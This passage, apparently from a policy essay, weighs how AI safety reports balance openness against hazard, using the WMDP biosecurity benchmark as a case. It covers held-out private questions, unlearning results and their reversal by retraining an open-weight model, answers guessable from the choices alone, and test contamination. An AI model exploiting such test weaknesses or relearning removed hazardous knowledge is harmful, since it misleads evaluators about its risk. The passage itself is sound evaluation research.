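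Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. They considered general science harmless and wanted models to keep it. Their test, WMDP, leaves out the most hazardous knowledge and covers the level in between, which they described as the precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. A model that knows this material is more likely to know the most hazardous material too.

The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers reviewed the test against American export controls, which restrict sharing some technical information with foreigners.

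The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions. When the researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the models, the scores on both sets fell together. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones. But the team tested only two models, and with only 122 questions, each private score has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points.

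Publishing the test also helped people working on safeguards. Unlearning cut the larger model's biology score from 76% to 31% (guessing would give 25%), while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 73% to 69%. Anyone with a better method can try it on the same questions. Unlearning also removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology, and it didn't stop people from teaching an open-weight model the material again.

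The compromise makes WMDP a weaker measure of danger. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a model that knows the separate facts may be unable to combine them into a working plan. The test was therefore more useful when models did badly on it. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, and the margins of error of the top three overlapped.

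Some of those points come from good guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, describes the biology test as "known to be gameable". Its researchers discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, without seeing the question, and had 868 left. The later version of the biology test has 1,273 questions, so about a third were guessable in this way. If the three models had been choosing at random, independently of one another, all three would have been right on only about

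$$1{,}273 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 \approx 20$$

questions. WMDP has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen it in training.

Reflection's trial of 20 people involved a similar compromise. The specialists who wrote the marking scheme left out several key indicators so that the scheme wouldn't itself be hazardous. A plan could therefore score highly and still lack something essential. This made little difference in a trial where 17 people scored zero, but it would be a serious problem if most people did well.

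UK AISI could use WMDP's method to show readers what its tests are like. It could publish questions from just outside the hazardous area and report models' scores on both the public and private sets, so that readers can see how closely the scores match. It would still need the private questions to measure the danger itself.

### No documented case of a report helping an attacker

There is no publicly documented case of a government AI safety report helping an attacker. This is some evidence that the details published so far, mostly trends, scores and types of task, haven't caused frequent, visible harm. We can't infer from it whether hazardous test items or laboratory instructions would help an attacker, because governments haven't published them.

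Even for scores and trends, the evidence is weak. When $n$ reports have led to no known case, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about $3/n$. If investigators would notice only a share $d$ of cases, the limit rises to

$$\frac{3}{n \times d}.$$

With 30 reports and no known cases, the true rate could still be as high as one report in ten, even if investigators would have noticed every case. If they would have noticed only a quarter of cases, it could be as high as four in ten. The real rate is probably far lower, but three years without a known case can't establish that, and even a very low rate would be too high if the result were a pandemic.

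If a report helped an attacker, the link would probably be hard to detect. Attackers don't publish their sources, and a report that saved someone a week of searching might leave no trace. If police or an intelligence service did find a link, they might keep it secret for the same reasons that governments withhold other evidence about attackers.

The lack of public accounts linking these reports to an attack would also be expected if withholding had worked, or if it had never been necessary. To find out which is true, researchers would need to compare reports that withheld a kind of detail with similar publications that printed it. WMDP allows a partial comparison because it prints thousands of test questions. No public account links it to an attack either, but investigators would have the same trouble detecting a link. Its creators had also already removed the questions they thought most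 dangerous.
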